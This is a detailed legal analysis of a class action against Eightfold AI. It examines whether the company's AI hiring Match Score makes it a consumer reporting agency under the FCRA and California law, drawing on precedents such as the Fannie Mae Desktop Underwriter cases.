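1. Ana tells Eightfold that her file leaves out three years of financial modelling.
2. Within five business days, Eightfold passes the dispute on to whoever supplied the information.
3. Eightfold investigates free of charge within 30 days, or up to 45 if Ana sends more relevant information in the meantime.
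4. If the entry is wrong or incomplete, or if Eightfold cannot verify it, Eightfold corrects or deletes it.
5. Within five business days of finishing, Eightfold sends Ana the result and a report based on the revised file, which would presumably include a new Match Score.

Eightfold could drop a dispute that it reasonably considered frivolous, but would have to tell Ana why. If the investigation did not resolve the dispute, she could add a statement to her file, which Eightfold could limit to 100 words if it helped her write it. She could also have Eightfold notify employers who had received the disputed information in the past two years, but they would not have to reconsider her.

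### Bhaumik's application to Microsoft

In July 2025 Bhaumik applied for the "Responsible AI" job at Microsoft and received an automated rejection two days later. The table assumes that Microsoft obtained a Match Score for her and that the score was a consumer report. The last column contains allegations, and Microsoft is not a defendant.

| Step | Who had the duty | What the FCRA would require | What Bhaumik alleges |
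|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Microsoft | A separate written notice that it might obtain a report | She received none |
| Authorisation | Microsoft | Her written permission | She had not authorised Microsoft to receive a report |
| Certification | Microsoft to give it, Eightfold to obtain it | A statement that Microsoft had complied and would comply | Eightfold never obtained one |
| Information for the employer | Eightfold | A summary of her rights and a notice of Microsoft's duties | Eightfold supplied neither |
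| Before the rejection | Microsoft | A copy of the report and a description of her rights | She received neither |
| Accuracy | Eightfold | Reasonable procedures | Her data may have been wrong, but she identifies no specific error |
| File and disputes | Eightfold | Disclosure and investigation on request | She does not say that she made a request |

The FCRA neither bans automated rejections nor sets a minimum time for considering an application, so the speed of the rejection was not in itself a breach. Microsoft could have complied within two days by asking Bhaumik for permission when she applied and promptly sending her the report, but she says it did neither.

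She does not know why Microsoft rejected her. A low score could explain an automated rejection after two days, but so could a simple filter, such as one that removes everyone who answers no to a question about a required qualification. If Microsoft used such a filter and ignored the score, it did not owe her a copy of the report before rejecting her. The duties in the first four rows of the table would still apply, because they arise when an employer obtains a report, whether or not it uses the report.

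Bhaumik also complains that she could not opt out of the scoring without harming her chances. The FCRA would give her only limited help with this, because an applicant can refuse permission, but these provisions don't require an employer to consider someone who refuses.

### What the federal claim accuses Eightfold of

Of these duties, the plaintiffs' federal claim covers only the employer certification under section 1681b(b)(1), the notice to employers, and the procedures for controlling what goes into reports and who receives them.

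The plaintiffs cite section 1681b(e) for the notice and the procedures, which is almost certainly a mistake. That subsection lets people remove their names from the lists that agencies supply for unsolicited offers of credit and insurance, and has nothing to do with hiring. The notice to employers is in section 1681e(d), which the plaintiffs cite correctly earlier in the complaint, and the duty to have procedures is in section 1681e(a). They cite section 1681e again when arguing that the breaches were wilful, so Eightfold can hardly have misunderstood them. The error is unlikely to affect the outcome.

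A less trivial problem is the plaintiffs' claim that Eightfold supplied reports "without a permissible purpose" because it had no certification. Employment is one of the permissible purposes listed in section 1681b(a), and Microsoft was plainly considering Bhaumik for a job. It would be more accurate to say that the purpose was allowed but Eightfold had not met the extra conditions for it. The allegation about forbidden information also has little support. The law restricts old adverse information and medical details, for example, but the plaintiffs do not point to any such item in either woman's profile.

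The plaintiffs do not plead breaches of the duties on accuracy, file disclosure or disputes as separate federal violations. They describe those duties as background and say that applicants have lost the benefit of them. This is understandable for disclosure and disputes, because those duties depend on a request and neither woman alleges that she asked for her file or disputed an entry. The duty of accuracy does not depend on a request, but the plaintiffs have no specific error to point to.

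Some summaries of the case describe the women's grievance fairly but don't distinguish it from the federal claim against Eightfold, which is narrower. Bloomberg Government reported that the alleged violation was the failure to let applicants correct inaccuracies, and Akin wrote that Eightfold compiled data without making the necessary disclosures or obtaining consent.

The narrower claim lets the plaintiffs win without proving that either profile contained a mistake, but it could fail if Eightfold produces signed certifications from Microsoft and PayPal. That seems unlikely, because a company that believes the FCRA does not cover its software has little reason to collect FCRA certifications from its customers.

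### What California adds

Kistler and Bhaumik both live in California, where the ICRAA, a state law on "investigative consumer reports", would give them further rights. In federal law that term means reports based on personal interviews, but the law firm Littler notes that California defines it much more broadly. *Civil Code section 1786.2*, as published by Public.Law, covers reports with information on a person's character or personal characteristics "obtained through any means", so the law could apply even if Eightfold interviewed nobody.

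California's most useful addition for applicants may be the requirement that the standalone disclosure give the agency's name and contact details. Under section 1786.16 of the state's Civil Code, the disclosure must also identify the report's purpose, describe the nature and scope of the investigation, and tell the applicant where to read about the agency's privacy practices, including whether her data will leave the United States. Federal law only requires the disclosure to say that the employer may obtain a report. With the California disclosure, Bhaumik would have known in July 2025 that Eightfold was assessing her and how to contact it.

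Microsoft's headquarters are in Washington State, but that would probably not exempt it from California's duty to make a separate disclosure. According to Cooley's *New California Requirements for Background Check Disclosures*, the duty applies to "any person" who obtains such a report for employment purposes.

California also requires the employer to offer a box that the applicant can tick to request a copy of the report. If she ticks it, the employer must send the copy within three business days of receiving the report, whether or not it rejects her. This rule alone might not have helped Bhaumik in time, because she was rejected after two days. The federal rule would still require the employer to give her a copy before rejecting her based on the score.

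Under California law, Eightfold would need the certification before its software calculated a score. Federal law forbids an agency only to furnish an employment report without the certification, but Civil Code section 1786.12, on Public.Law, forbids it to "prepare or furnish" one. Section 1786.20, on Counsel Stack, also requires a written agreement that the employer will use reports only for permitted purposes. It also requires the agency to keep each report for two years after supplying it, so if Bhaumik's score from July 2025 was a report, Eightfold must keep it until July 2027. This requirement could matter a good deal to plaintiffs who have never seen their scores.

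After rejecting an applicant, the employer must tell them about the report and name the agency that made it. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1786.40* applies this requirement whenever an employer denies somebody a job "under circumstances in which a report regarding the consumer was obtained", so the report need not have caused the rejection. Microsoft would have had to tell Bhaumik about Eightfold even if it had rejected her through a simple filter.

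Californians also have a stronger claim to see the score itself. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1786.10* lets a person inspect all the files an agency keeps on her and contains no exemption for scores or predictors. Under Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1786.22*, the agency must explain any "coded information" in writing. An applicant could argue that a bare "3.5" is a code, although the legislature presumably did not have machine learning in mind in 1975. Federal law may give applicants more access to sources, however. California lets an agency withhold many of the sources it used only for an investigative report, and because the state defines such reports broadly, the exception is broad too.

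The dispute procedure is similar to the federal one and has the same 30-day limit. Section 1786.24, also on Counsel Stack, lets an unsatisfied applicant file a statement of up to 500 words, compared with 100 under federal law. She can also ask the agency to notify every employer that received the disputed information in the past two years, without naming each one.

California restricts the reuse of old information too. Under Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1786.30*, an agency may not repeat adverse information in a later report unless it verifies the information again or received it within the previous three months. The rule exempts public records that the agency has brought up to date. Bhaumik applied to Microsoft in July and again about five months later, on 16 December. If Eightfold had kept adverse information from the first application, it would have had to verify it again before using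 it in the second. She does not allege that this happened, and it is unclear what would count as adverse in a file made up mostly of job titles and skills.

At least one of California's rules fits a Match Score badly. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1786.29* requires the first page of a report to carry a notice in bold type that the report's accuracy is not guaranteed, only that the information "is accurately copied from public records". That notice makes sense for a list of court convictions, but it would be wrong on a Match Score, which Eightfold does not copy from any public record. This mismatch gives Eightfold a modest argument that the legislature had conventional background checks in mind, although the phrase "any means" in the definition supports a broader reading.

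The plaintiffs' state claim is broader than their federal one because it includes the notice and dispute procedures. The dispute part is weak because neither woman says she disputed anything. The employer must give the notice after a rejection. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1786.50* makes both employers and agencies liable for their breaches, so an applicant could sue Microsoft or PayPal directly over that notice.

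## Is Eightfold a consumer reporting agency or a software supplier?

Eightfold owes applicants these duties only if it is a consumer reporting agency. Kistler and Bhaumik argue that employers pay Eightfold to assess people, much as they pay a background-check company. Eightfold replies that it supplies software and that employers do the assessing. In the closest precedent, a 2019 decision about mortgage software, the software's owner won, but the court's reasoning applies less well to Eightfold than it might seem.

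### The applicants' argument

Payment is the easiest part of the definition to prove. The plaintiffs in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* say in their complaint that Eightfold profits from its contracts with PayPal and other employers. Eightfold could answer that customers pay for software, not individual reports, but the Act does not require a price per report. A credit bureau that charged lenders a flat annual subscription would still be working for fees.

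Eightfold can hardly deny that it does this work regularly, since it advertises that it screens "millions" of candidates.

The plaintiffs say that Eightfold both assembles and evaluates information. They allege that it assembles information by combining what the applicant submits with the employer's personnel records, public sources and Eightfold's own data on job applicants, and they compare this with the way a credit bureau builds a file. But their wording isn't always careful. In one paragraph they come very close to Eightfold's defence by writing that its platform "enables employers to" create job profiles and "assemble internal and external data for job applicants".

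The plaintiffs have a stronger argument about evaluating. The Act does not define the word, but a program that compares Ana's career with a job and rates the match out of five seems to evaluate information about her in the ordinary sense. The Act also covers companies that engage in this practice "in whole or in part", so Eightfold could qualify even if the bank does some of the evaluating itself by describing the job and choosing the ideal candidates.

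The plaintiffs infer Eightfold's purpose from what it sells. A recruiter can do little with a Match Score except assess a candidate, and Eightfold markets it for that use. The plaintiffs also quote Eightfold's claim that recruiters can focus on "final decisions", although their footnote cites a page about a different product, an AI interviewer. They treat Microsoft and PayPal as third parties because they are separate companies from Eightfold.

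Suppose the bank paid an outside firm whose staff read every CV and graded it from 0 to 5. The firm would be evaluating information on applicants, for a fee, so that the bank could use the grades in hiring. The plaintiffs say there is "no AI-exemption" to the Act, so in their view it should apply in the same way when a program does the grading.

The law firm Fox Rothschild, in its analysis of the case, describes a consumer reporting agency as any entity that assembles or evaluates consumer information "from external sources" and supplies it to others for a purpose the Act covers. The Act's definition does not include the words "from external sources". If a court requires outside sources anyway, the plaintiffs will need to prove their allegations that Eightfold used outside data. Otherwise, they could win even if Eightfold scored people on their CVs alone.

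California's definition helps the plaintiffs more than the federal one because, by their account, the ICRAA covers companies that collect, compile, transmit or communicate information about people, as well as those that assemble or evaluate it. Eightfold would struggle to argue that it does none of these things with an application that arrives through its own web pages. But both laws also require that the company act for the purpose of supplying reports to third parties, so Eightfold could defeat both the state and federal claims by showing that it does not have that purpose.

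### Eightfold's argument

According to MLex, Eightfold argued in its April 2026 motion to dismiss that the FCRA does not cover software that analyses information from applicants for an employer's internal use. Each part of this argument corresponds to a part of the definition. If the information comes from the applicants, Eightfold has not assembled it. If employers build the software into their own personnel systems, the employers evaluate the information, and if the result is for internal use, nobody has supplied a report to a third party. On this view, a bank that looks at Ana's Match Score is analysing its own applicant with its own tools, as it might with a spreadsheet.

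Eightfold repeated the point in its reply brief of July 2026. "No doubt, FCRA is a lasting solution — just to a different problem," its lawyers wrote, in a passage that MLex quotes. They added that the Act regulates agencies "regardless of the technology they use" and that AI does not change who counts as one. So neither side is asking for a special rule for AI. Eightfold's position doesn't depend on arguing that Congress did not have machine learning in mind in 1970.

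Eightfold will find it hard to win at this stage by arguing that all its information comes from applicants. Kistler and Bhaumik allege that it adds data from third parties, and for now the judge must accept their factual allegations. The judge does not have to accept bare legal conclusions, such as the claim that Eightfold "is a Consumer Reporting Agency". The judge may also read documents the plaintiffs rely on, including Eightfold's privacy policy, in which the company admits to collecting some career information from other websites when customers ask it to.

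Eightfold therefore has better prospects with arguments that would work even if some of the data came from outside. It can argue that what customers do with its tool is their conduct, not its own. It can also deny that it has the required purpose of supplying consumer reports to others. Before Eightfold filed its motion, lawyers at Epstein Becker Green suggested in the National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) that AI companies arguably don't handle applicants' information for that purpose.

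Eightfold might also be the employer's agent. Fox Rothschild advises software companies to consider whether they could structure their business this way to stay outside the FCRA. If Eightfold were simply PayPal's agent, giving PayPal a score would be like one department sending a memo to another. Eightfold's contract terms, under which it only processes data on the employer's behalf, support this view. But a supplier that calls itself an agent to avoid the FCRA may make itself easier to sue for discrimination. Epstein Becker Green reports that in a discrimination suit against Workday, another supplier of hiring software, a federal judge let the plaintiffs proceed on the theory that Workday was itself liable as the employers' agent.

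Judge Gonzalez Rogers had not ruled on the motion by about September 2026. A dismissal might not be final, because judges often let plaintiffs amend a dismissed complaint.

### The Fannie Mae decision

The most important precedent is the Ninth Circuit's 2019 decision in *Zabriskie v. Fed. Nat'l Mortgage Ass'n*. Judge Gonzalez Rogers has to follow it because the Ninth Circuit hears appeals from federal courts in California.

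The defendant was the Federal National Mortgage Association, known as Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from the lenders that issue them. It licenses a program called Desktop Underwriter to lenders, who use it to check whether Fannie Mae would buy a particular loan. The law firm WBK sets out the relevant rules in its note on the case, *9th Circuit*. Fannie Mae would not buy a loan if the borrower had been through a foreclosure in the past seven years, or a short sale in the past two. (In a short sale, the owner sells a home for less than the mortgage debt, with the lender's agreement.)

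The Zabriskies had a short sale, but the software treated it as a foreclosure. Somebody whose short sale was three years old would have waited long enough, but this error would add another four years. The Zabriskies alleged that lenders turned them down because of the error. They sued Fannie Mae under the FCRA's accuracy rule, which applies only to consumer reporting agencies.

The trial judge decided that Fannie Mae was a consumer reporting agency. Hudson Cook's *Ninth Circuit Rules Fannie Mae Not Consumer Reporting Agency Under FCRA* (2019) explains that the judge did so because the software "evaluates" consumer credit information when Fannie Mae licenses it to lenders. Kistler and Bhaumik make a very similar claim about Eightfold. The Fannie Mae case went to a jury trial, and the Zabriskies won a judgment.

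#### Two versions of the opinion

The Ninth Circuit reversed that judgment by two votes to one on 9 January 2019, and replaced its opinion with an amended one that October. The outcome stayed the same, but the reasoning changed in a way that matters a good deal to Eightfold.

Judge Clifford Wallace's January opinion strongly favours software makers. Justia's *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019) summarises the holding that Fannie Mae did not regularly assemble or evaluate consumer information and did not have the required purpose either. Wallace reasoned that when someone uses a tool to do something, the user is the one doing it, not the toolmaker. By the same reasoning, the bank evaluates Ana, and Eightfold only makes the software the bank uses.

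Wallace relied partly on a 2011 report by the staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had enforced the FCRA longer than any other agency. The report compiled the staff's interpretations of the FCRA from the previous 40 years. The staff wrote that a company selling software that its customers use to process credit reports is not a consumer reporting agency, because the company does not assemble or evaluate any information itself. This view was not binding, and it fits software that the customer runs on its own better than software that the supplier hosts.

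In the amended opinion, the court based its decision on Fannie Mae's purpose. According to Justia's summary of that version, the Act did not cover Fannie Mae even if the software did assemble or evaluate borrowers' information, since Fannie Mae's aim was not to supply third parties with consumer reports. The court therefore no longer needed to decide whether a toolmaker evaluates consumer information.

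Eightfold can still argue that its customers do the evaluating, and can point out that Ninth Circuit judges agreed with that reasoning in a January 2019 opinion. But the court later replaced that opinion, so it is no longer the law. Some law firms' notes on that case, including those by Hudson Cook and WBK, date from the same month and describe the original opinion. Under the amended opinion, Eightfold needs to show that its purpose resembles Fannie Mae's.

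Fannie Mae created the software for a rather unusual purpose, to let lenders find out whether Fannie Mae would buy their loans, so it was a party to the business that the software served. Wallace also pointed out that Congress had set up Fannie Mae to deal with lenders, not borrowers. A consumer reporting agency has to disclose files to consumers and investigate their disputes, so treating Fannie Mae as one would have given it a role that Congress had kept it out of. Eightfold has no such position in federal law.

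#### The dissent and an earlier case

Judge Robert Lasnik dissented and would have upheld the trial judge's conclusion that Fannie Mae was a consumer reporting agency. The law firm Allen Matkins suggested at the time that future plaintiffs could use the dissent as a model, and Kistler and Bhaumik's argument resembles it. But they cannot rely on the dissent as law, because the majority rejected Lasnik's view.

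The Ninth Circuit had already dealt with the problem in *McCalmont v. FNMA*, in which another couple complained that Desktop Underwriter could not distinguish a foreclosure from other bad credit events. A trial judge dismissed their suit, but the Ninth Circuit revived it. The court decided only that the couple had alleged enough to suggest that Fannie Mae might be acting as a consumer reporting agency, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ninth Circuit Reverses Dismissal of Plaintiffs FCRA Complaint Against Fannie Mae* (2017).

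Judge Carlos Bea dissented in *McCalmont*, partly because he thought the software's findings showed only whether Fannie Mae could buy the loan and did not communicate anything about the couple. Eightfold could say something similar about a Match Score, which measures the fit between a person and one job. But the comparison is not very close, because a score based on Ana's skills and past employers fairly obviously depends on information about her.

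*McCalmont* helps the plaintiffs mainly because the court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, as Judge Gonzalez Rogers is now, and thought the couple deserved a chance to produce evidence. The *Zabriskie* judges ruled after a trial, when they knew how the software worked and why Fannie Mae had built it. But *McCalmont* is unpublished, so it does not bind other judges, and it came before *Zabriskie*.

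Since then, at least one judge in the Northern District of California, where *Kistler* is pending, has treated *Zabriskie* as decisive. In *Banneck v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), a borrower claimed that an inaccurate Desktop Underwriter report had hurt his loan application. He sued under the FCRA and a California credit reporting law, though not the one that Kistler and Bhaumik use. *Banneck* involved the same defendant and software as *Zabriskie*, so it offers little guidance on how far *Zabriskie* extends to other companies.

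### How courts decide what a company's purpose is

Another appeals court considered purpose in May 2019, between the two versions of *Zabriskie*. In *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters*, a public health department in Georgia looked up a job applicant in CLEAR, a database that Thomson Reuters sells to investigators. CLEAR wrongly showed a criminal conviction, and the department rejected the applicant.

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, ruled for Thomson Reuters. It held that a company is a consumer reporting agency only if it specifically intends the information it supplies to be a consumer report. Thomson Reuters did not intend this. It made customers promise not to use CLEAR for decisions about hiring, credit or insurance, and it took steps to enforce that promise, which the Georgia department had broken.

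*Kidd* is not binding in California, and its facts help Kistler and Bhaumik. Thomson Reuters told customers not to use its product for hiring, whereas Eightfold sells the Match Score only for hiring, so employers that rank candidates with it are using it as intended.

Eightfold might still argue from *Kidd* that it intended to supply software, not a "consumer report" in the legal sense. That reading would make the Act very easy to avoid, since a background-check company could escape it by calling its reports something else. The FTC rejected this kind of escape in 2013, after acting against a company whose mobile apps searched criminal records. In a notice that the plaintiffs cite, it warned businesses that "just saying you're not a consumer reporting agency isn't enough". The better reading of *Kidd* is probably that the company must intend customers to use its information for hiring or another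 purpose that the Act covers, as Eightfold clearly does.

*Sweet v. LinkedIn* is more helpful to Eightfold. The plaintiffs objected to a LinkedIn feature that let paying users find people who had worked with a job candidate and ask them for references. Magistrate Judge Paul Grewal, in the same federal district, dismissed the suit in an *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2015). He reasoned partly that LinkedIn gathered work histories from its members to share them as the members wished, not to make consumer reports.

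Eightfold can argue that applicants also submit their CVs because they want an employer to consider them. The comparison is reasonable in that respect, but LinkedIn's feature listed possible referees and left the judgment to whoever called them. Eightfold gives the employer a rating, and Kistler and Bhaumik say they did not know anybody was producing one.

### Is Eightfold like Fannie Mae?

The table compares the two products on the facts most likely to matter.

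| | Fannie Mae | Eightfold |
|---|---|---|
| Outside data | Credit reports, which the lender orders from credit bureaus | LinkedIn data if the employer connects it, and much more according to the plaintiffs |
| Data kept across customers | The ruling did not depend on this | The plaintiffs allege it, while Eightfold says it anonymises data before training on them |
| Who runs the system | Fannie Mae sets the rules and the lender enters the loan | Eightfold trains the model and hosts application pages, and the employer sets up the job |
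| What the customer learns | Whether Fannie Mae would buy the loan | How well a person fits the customer's own job |

The last row favours the plaintiffs most. Fannie Mae was deciding whether it would buy the loan. Eightfold has no such decision to make, because it will never employ Ana. It tells the bank how suitable she is for a job there. In this respect it is closer to a credit bureau, which tells a lender about a borrower but does not lend the money.

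Eightfold can reply that a company does not become a consumer reporting agency just because it can foresee that customers will rely on its product when they make decisions about people. Lenders evidently did turn people down because of Fannie Mae's findings, and the Ninth Circuit still ruled for Fannie Mae. Eightfold can also say that its purpose is to help employers analyse their own applicants. But a Match Score has no use apart from informing the employer's decision about an applicant, whereas Fannie Mae could explain its software without mentioning the lender's decision about the borrower.

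#### Who runs the software and sends the score?

Eightfold describes its product as something employers build into their own systems, but the plaintiffs' account of how they applied suggests that Eightfold does more than that. Kistler reached PayPal's application form through an Eightfold web address, and the plaintiffs say the platform generates the pages on which people apply. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*, an opinion piece that opposes stretching the Act to cover software developers, says the plaintiffs' allegation concerns a "cloud-based platform". If that is right, Ana's application goes to computers that Eightfold controls, where its model calculates the score, and the result appears on a recruiter's screen at the bank.

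Hosting the software weakens the comparison between Eightfold and a seller who hands over a program and has no further role. It also makes it easier to say that Eightfold communicates something to the bank, because information passes from Eightfold's system to the bank's staff. But hosting alone cannot make a company a consumer reporting agency. Email and payroll providers also hold a great deal of personal information on their own computers, and nobody thinks an email provider becomes a consumer reporting agency when an employer opens a message from an applicant.

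Who supplies the judgment matters more. The bank specifies the job's requirements and may add examples of good employees. In a passage the plaintiffs quote, Eightfold says the score measures the match to requirements "as specified by the calibration of the job position". But Eightfold chose the features and trained the model that weights them, so a recruiter who sees 3 stars is relying on Eightfold's view of which careers lead where. The two companies seem to share the evaluating, and under the words "in whole or in part", a share may be enough to make Eightfold a consumer reporting agency.

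#### Information that follows an applicant

A credit bureau keeps a file on each person and uses it to serve many lenders. The plaintiffs say that Eightfold can likewise reuse an applicant's data for later jobs. They also cite marketing in which Eightfold claims to have "10 years of aggregated, anonymized talent and data learnings" and a platform that learns from "every talent decision".

Eightfold's marketing is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that Eightfold uses data from past hiring for its own business, which a passive supplier would not do. But "aggregated" and "anonymized" data are not a file on Ana. Although the model may have learned patterns from other people's careers, the bank receives no fact about Ana that came from another employer.

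It would be very different if PayPal could see, or its Match Scores reflected, something an applicant had told only Microsoft. Eightfold would then be passing information about a named person from one customer to another, and the result would be hard to call PayPal's internal analysis. Kistler would be a good test case because she has applied to several companies that she says use Eightfold. If the case reaches the exchange of evidence, her lawyers could ask whether Eightfold kept a separate profile of her for each employer or one profile used for all of them. So far, her lawyers have not given an example of information moving between customers.

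### Three versions of the product

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides describe different products. We can use Ana's application to the bank to test each description.

#### Only the application

Suppose the software's only information about Ana is her CV and her answers on the form, which it compares with the job description. This is the product that Eightfold describes in its motion, and the claim against it is weak.

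Eightfold has not assembled anything from elsewhere, and the bank already holds every fact that went into the score. As in the LinkedIn case, the person supplied the information about herself so that somebody would consider her for work. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026), another law firm's analysis, adds that if the inputs come largely from applicants, a court might decide that the applicants control what information the algorithm receives.

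But Ana does not control it completely. In the earlier example, her CV mentions three years of financial modelling, and the software fails to record them. The bank receives a score based on a version of her career that she never wrote and cannot see. The plaintiffs could also rely on the word "evaluating", since the firm that grades CVs by hand would also have only the CVs. They would need a judge who reads the definition literally and thinks grading applicants for an employer is enough to show the required purpose. That conclusion would not have to contradict *Zabriskie*, but it would bring a lot of ordinary hiring software under the Act, so most judges would probably hesitate.

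#### The employer's data as well

Now suppose the bank also supplies information. It names two of its best analysts as ideal candidates and connects its personnel system, which shows that Ana applied for another job there two years ago.

The claim is hardly any stronger now that Eightfold is combining several sources, and on one point it is weaker. All the new information belongs to the bank, so Eightfold looks even more like a contractor working on its customer's records. ZwillGen thinks a court could see little difference between the software and an internal scoring tool if the inputs are largely the employer's, or if the software is integrated into how the employer makes decisions. Banks have scored their own customers on their own records for decades, and the usual view is that this does not make the company that wrote the program a credit bureau.

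The plaintiffs would again rely on the word "evaluating". They could say that the bank knew the facts but not how to assess them, and paid Eightfold to do so. That fairly describes what a Match Score does, but also what much other business software does.

#### Outside data

Finally, suppose Ana's profile contains an outdated job title from another website. Neither she nor the bank put it there, and it lowers her score. This is much closer to what worried Congress in 1970, when companies sold employers information that the people it described had never seen.

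The strength of the claim depends on who obtained the job title. If the bank connects its own LinkedIn Recruiter account to Eightfold, it has arguably obtained the information itself and used Eightfold's software to analyze it. Fannie Mae's lenders did much the same with credit reports, and Fannie Mae did not become a consumer reporting agency just because those reports came from outside. On those facts, the claim against Eightfold would be arguable but uncertain.

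If Eightfold chose the website, collected the title and added it to Ana's profile, the claim is strong. Eightfold would clearly be assembling information on her to inform an employer about a candidate, and the bank would be paying for information it did not have. Even lawyers who advise companies tend to treat collecting outside data as the point at which a supplier may become an agency. Fox Rothschild tell suppliers to check whether they are operating as agencies if they collect candidate data from external sources, analyse it and pass on the results for hiring. Epstein Becker Green expect that a ruling for the plaintiffs would affect any AI tool that "compiles applicant data from third-party sources".

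Kistler and Bhaumik have alleged more or less this last version of the product, so they have a reasonable chance of surviving the motion to dismiss. At trial they would need evidence that Eightfold sells this product. Eightfold's own documents come closest to showing this for LinkedIn data, but the known route for that data depends on the employer's connection.

Different customers may also use different versions of the software. Morgan Stanley's auditors described a model that used only a CV and a job description, while another employer might connect every available data source. The Act covers a company that regularly does this work "in whole or in part", so Eightfold could be an agency because of what it does for some employers, even if PayPal and Microsoft had switched off the outside data. Kistler and Bhaumik would still have to show that the scores PayPal and Microsoft received were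 consumer reports.

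## Is a Match Score a consumer report?

Even if the court decides that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, the plaintiffs would still have to show that a Match Score is a consumer report. Epstein Becker Green reports that Eightfold denied this too in its motion to dismiss. Under the two parts of the definition that matter most here, the score must bear on one of seven listed subjects, such as "personal characteristics", and somebody must use it, or expect to use it, as a factor in hiring. The plaintiffs have a good case on both. One of the Act's exclusions might still apply, but the two most relevant ones fit Eightfold badly.

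### Does the score bear on personal characteristics?

In their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, Kistler and Bhaumik emphasise the most intrusive possibilities, describing profiles of an applicant's behaviour, attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes. If Eightfold sent the bank a rating of Ana's intelligence, it would clearly bear on her personal characteristics. Akin writes that Eightfold labels applicants "team player" or "introvert", but the plaintiffs do not use those words, and Eightfold's engineer does not mention such labels in his account of the Match Score.

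The plaintiffs probably don't need any of this, because ordinary facts about a career are enough. In *Sweet et al v. Linkedin Corporation* (2015), Magistrate Judge Grewal reviewed several authorities on the point. FTC staff wrote in 1998 that a person's employment history "unquestionably bears on his or her character, reputation, and other listed characteristics". In *Phillips v. Grendahl* (2002), a federal appeals court held that a list of a man's former employers bore on his mode of living because it showed that he had worked. Another appeals court said that "almost any information about consumers" arguably meets the test.

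Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) advises that the case for treating a tool's output as a consumer report gets stronger as the tool moves from organising facts, such as job titles and dates, to inferring a candidate's qualities. That is sensible advice for a company designing a product, but if a bare list of past employers meets this part of the definition, a tool that draws no inferences could meet it too.

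A Match Score is a conclusion drawn from Ana's employment history rather than the history itself. The closest case among those Grewal reviewed is *Ernst v. Dish Network* (2014), in which a federal judge in New York held that a report labelling somebody "high risk" met this part of the definition. That label is also a conclusion, and a cruder one than a score in half-point steps. Eightfold also gives the recruiter short explanations of how relevant the candidate's skills and past jobs are, which are even closer to the employment history the FTC staff had in mind.

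### A score for one job

Eightfold's best reply comes from one of its own documents, which the plaintiffs quote. The company wrote that the Match Score "is not a stand-alone score for a candidate" but a match between the candidate and a job's requirements. This is true, though incomplete. Ana's score of 3 for the analyst job would be useless to a hospital looking for a nurse, and the same CV might score 4.5 at another bank.

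However, information about how well a person fits something is still information about the person. If a flying school reports that an applicant is too tall for its cockpit, it has revealed something about his height as well as about the cockpit. The software ranks applicants for the bank's job by comparing them all with the same requirements, so if Ana gets 3 and another applicant gets 4.5, the difference comes from their skills, titles and past employers, as the software recorded them.

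The Act also doesn't require a report to be useful for every purpose. The test is whether the information bears on a person's eligibility, and eligibility is always for something specific. Lenders buy credit scores designed for one kind of loan, such as a car loan, and those scores still describe the borrower.

Eightfold might do better to argue that the score is partly information about employers' tastes. Its engineer describes the score as largely a forecast of which applicants recruiters will choose. If banks lost interest in people from retail, a retrained model might lower Ana's score although nothing about her had changed. But the software applies those tastes to Ana's own career, and the words "bearing on" require only a loose connection. The argument would also be awkward for Eightfold because it advertises a ranking by "likelihood of success".

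### Can a prediction be information?

The definition covers a communication of "any information", and Congress did not limit the Act to hard facts, so a Match Score could qualify even though it is a guess about the future. The files that Senator Proxmire complained of contained neighbours' opinions of a person's morals. An estimate that Ana has a 62 percent chance of success is at least as specific as a neighbour's opinion that she drinks too much. ZwillGen notes that courts have long treated reports containing opinions and reputation as covered, and have sometimes treated predictive reports the same way.

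The exemption for "risk scores or predictors", which lets an agency withhold them when somebody asks for her file, also suggests that scores are information under the Act. Congress would hardly have needed to exempt them from a duty to disclose information if it thought they were not information. This argument is awkward for Eightfold, which would want the exemption if it lost the case. Eightfold could not easily argue both that a Match Score is a "predictor" it may keep from Ana and that the Act does not cover predictors.

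#### When is a prediction inaccurate?

A consumer reporting agency must follow reasonable procedures for "maximum possible accuracy". Eightfold could argue that this duty makes no sense for a forecast, so Congress did not intend to cover forecasts. Whether that argument holds depends on what was wrong with the score.

Sometimes the data are wrong, as when the software missed Ana's three years of financial modelling and scored her half a star too low. It is natural to call that score inaccurate, and we can see the mistake without knowing the future.

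A score can also be inaccurate because the calculation is wrong, even if every fact in the file is correct. Suppose a programming error made the software multiply Ana's 62 percent by four instead of five. The result would be 2.48, which rounds to 2.5, when her score should have been 3.

Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026) summarises a similar case against Equifax, one of the largest credit bureaus. Borrowers alleged that a coding error between 17 March and 8 April 2022 changed some of the credit scores Equifax sent to third parties. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) treated this as a breach of the accuracy rule, finding in its *Equifax Inc. Consent Order* (2025) that Equifax had provided "inaccurate credit scores" to lenders and others because it lacked reasonable procedures.

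According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta's Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026), Equifax admitted supplying wrong scores but denied that the error affected the information in people's credit reports. A company that made that distinction could argue that its reports were accurate even though its scores were wrong. Duane Morris' *FCRA Class Action Survives Equifax's Motion To Dismiss* (2023) reports that in September 2023 the judge dismissed the borrowers' claims for negligence and an injunction but still kept their claim of a wilful breach of the FCRA. Equifax has since agreed to pay $100 million to settle with about 4 million people, and a judge gave preliminary approval on 17 August 2026.

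A settlement and a consent order are agreements, so neither is a court's final ruling that a score can be inaccurate. But the regulator evidently thought a score could be inaccurate, and the judge let the claim proceed.

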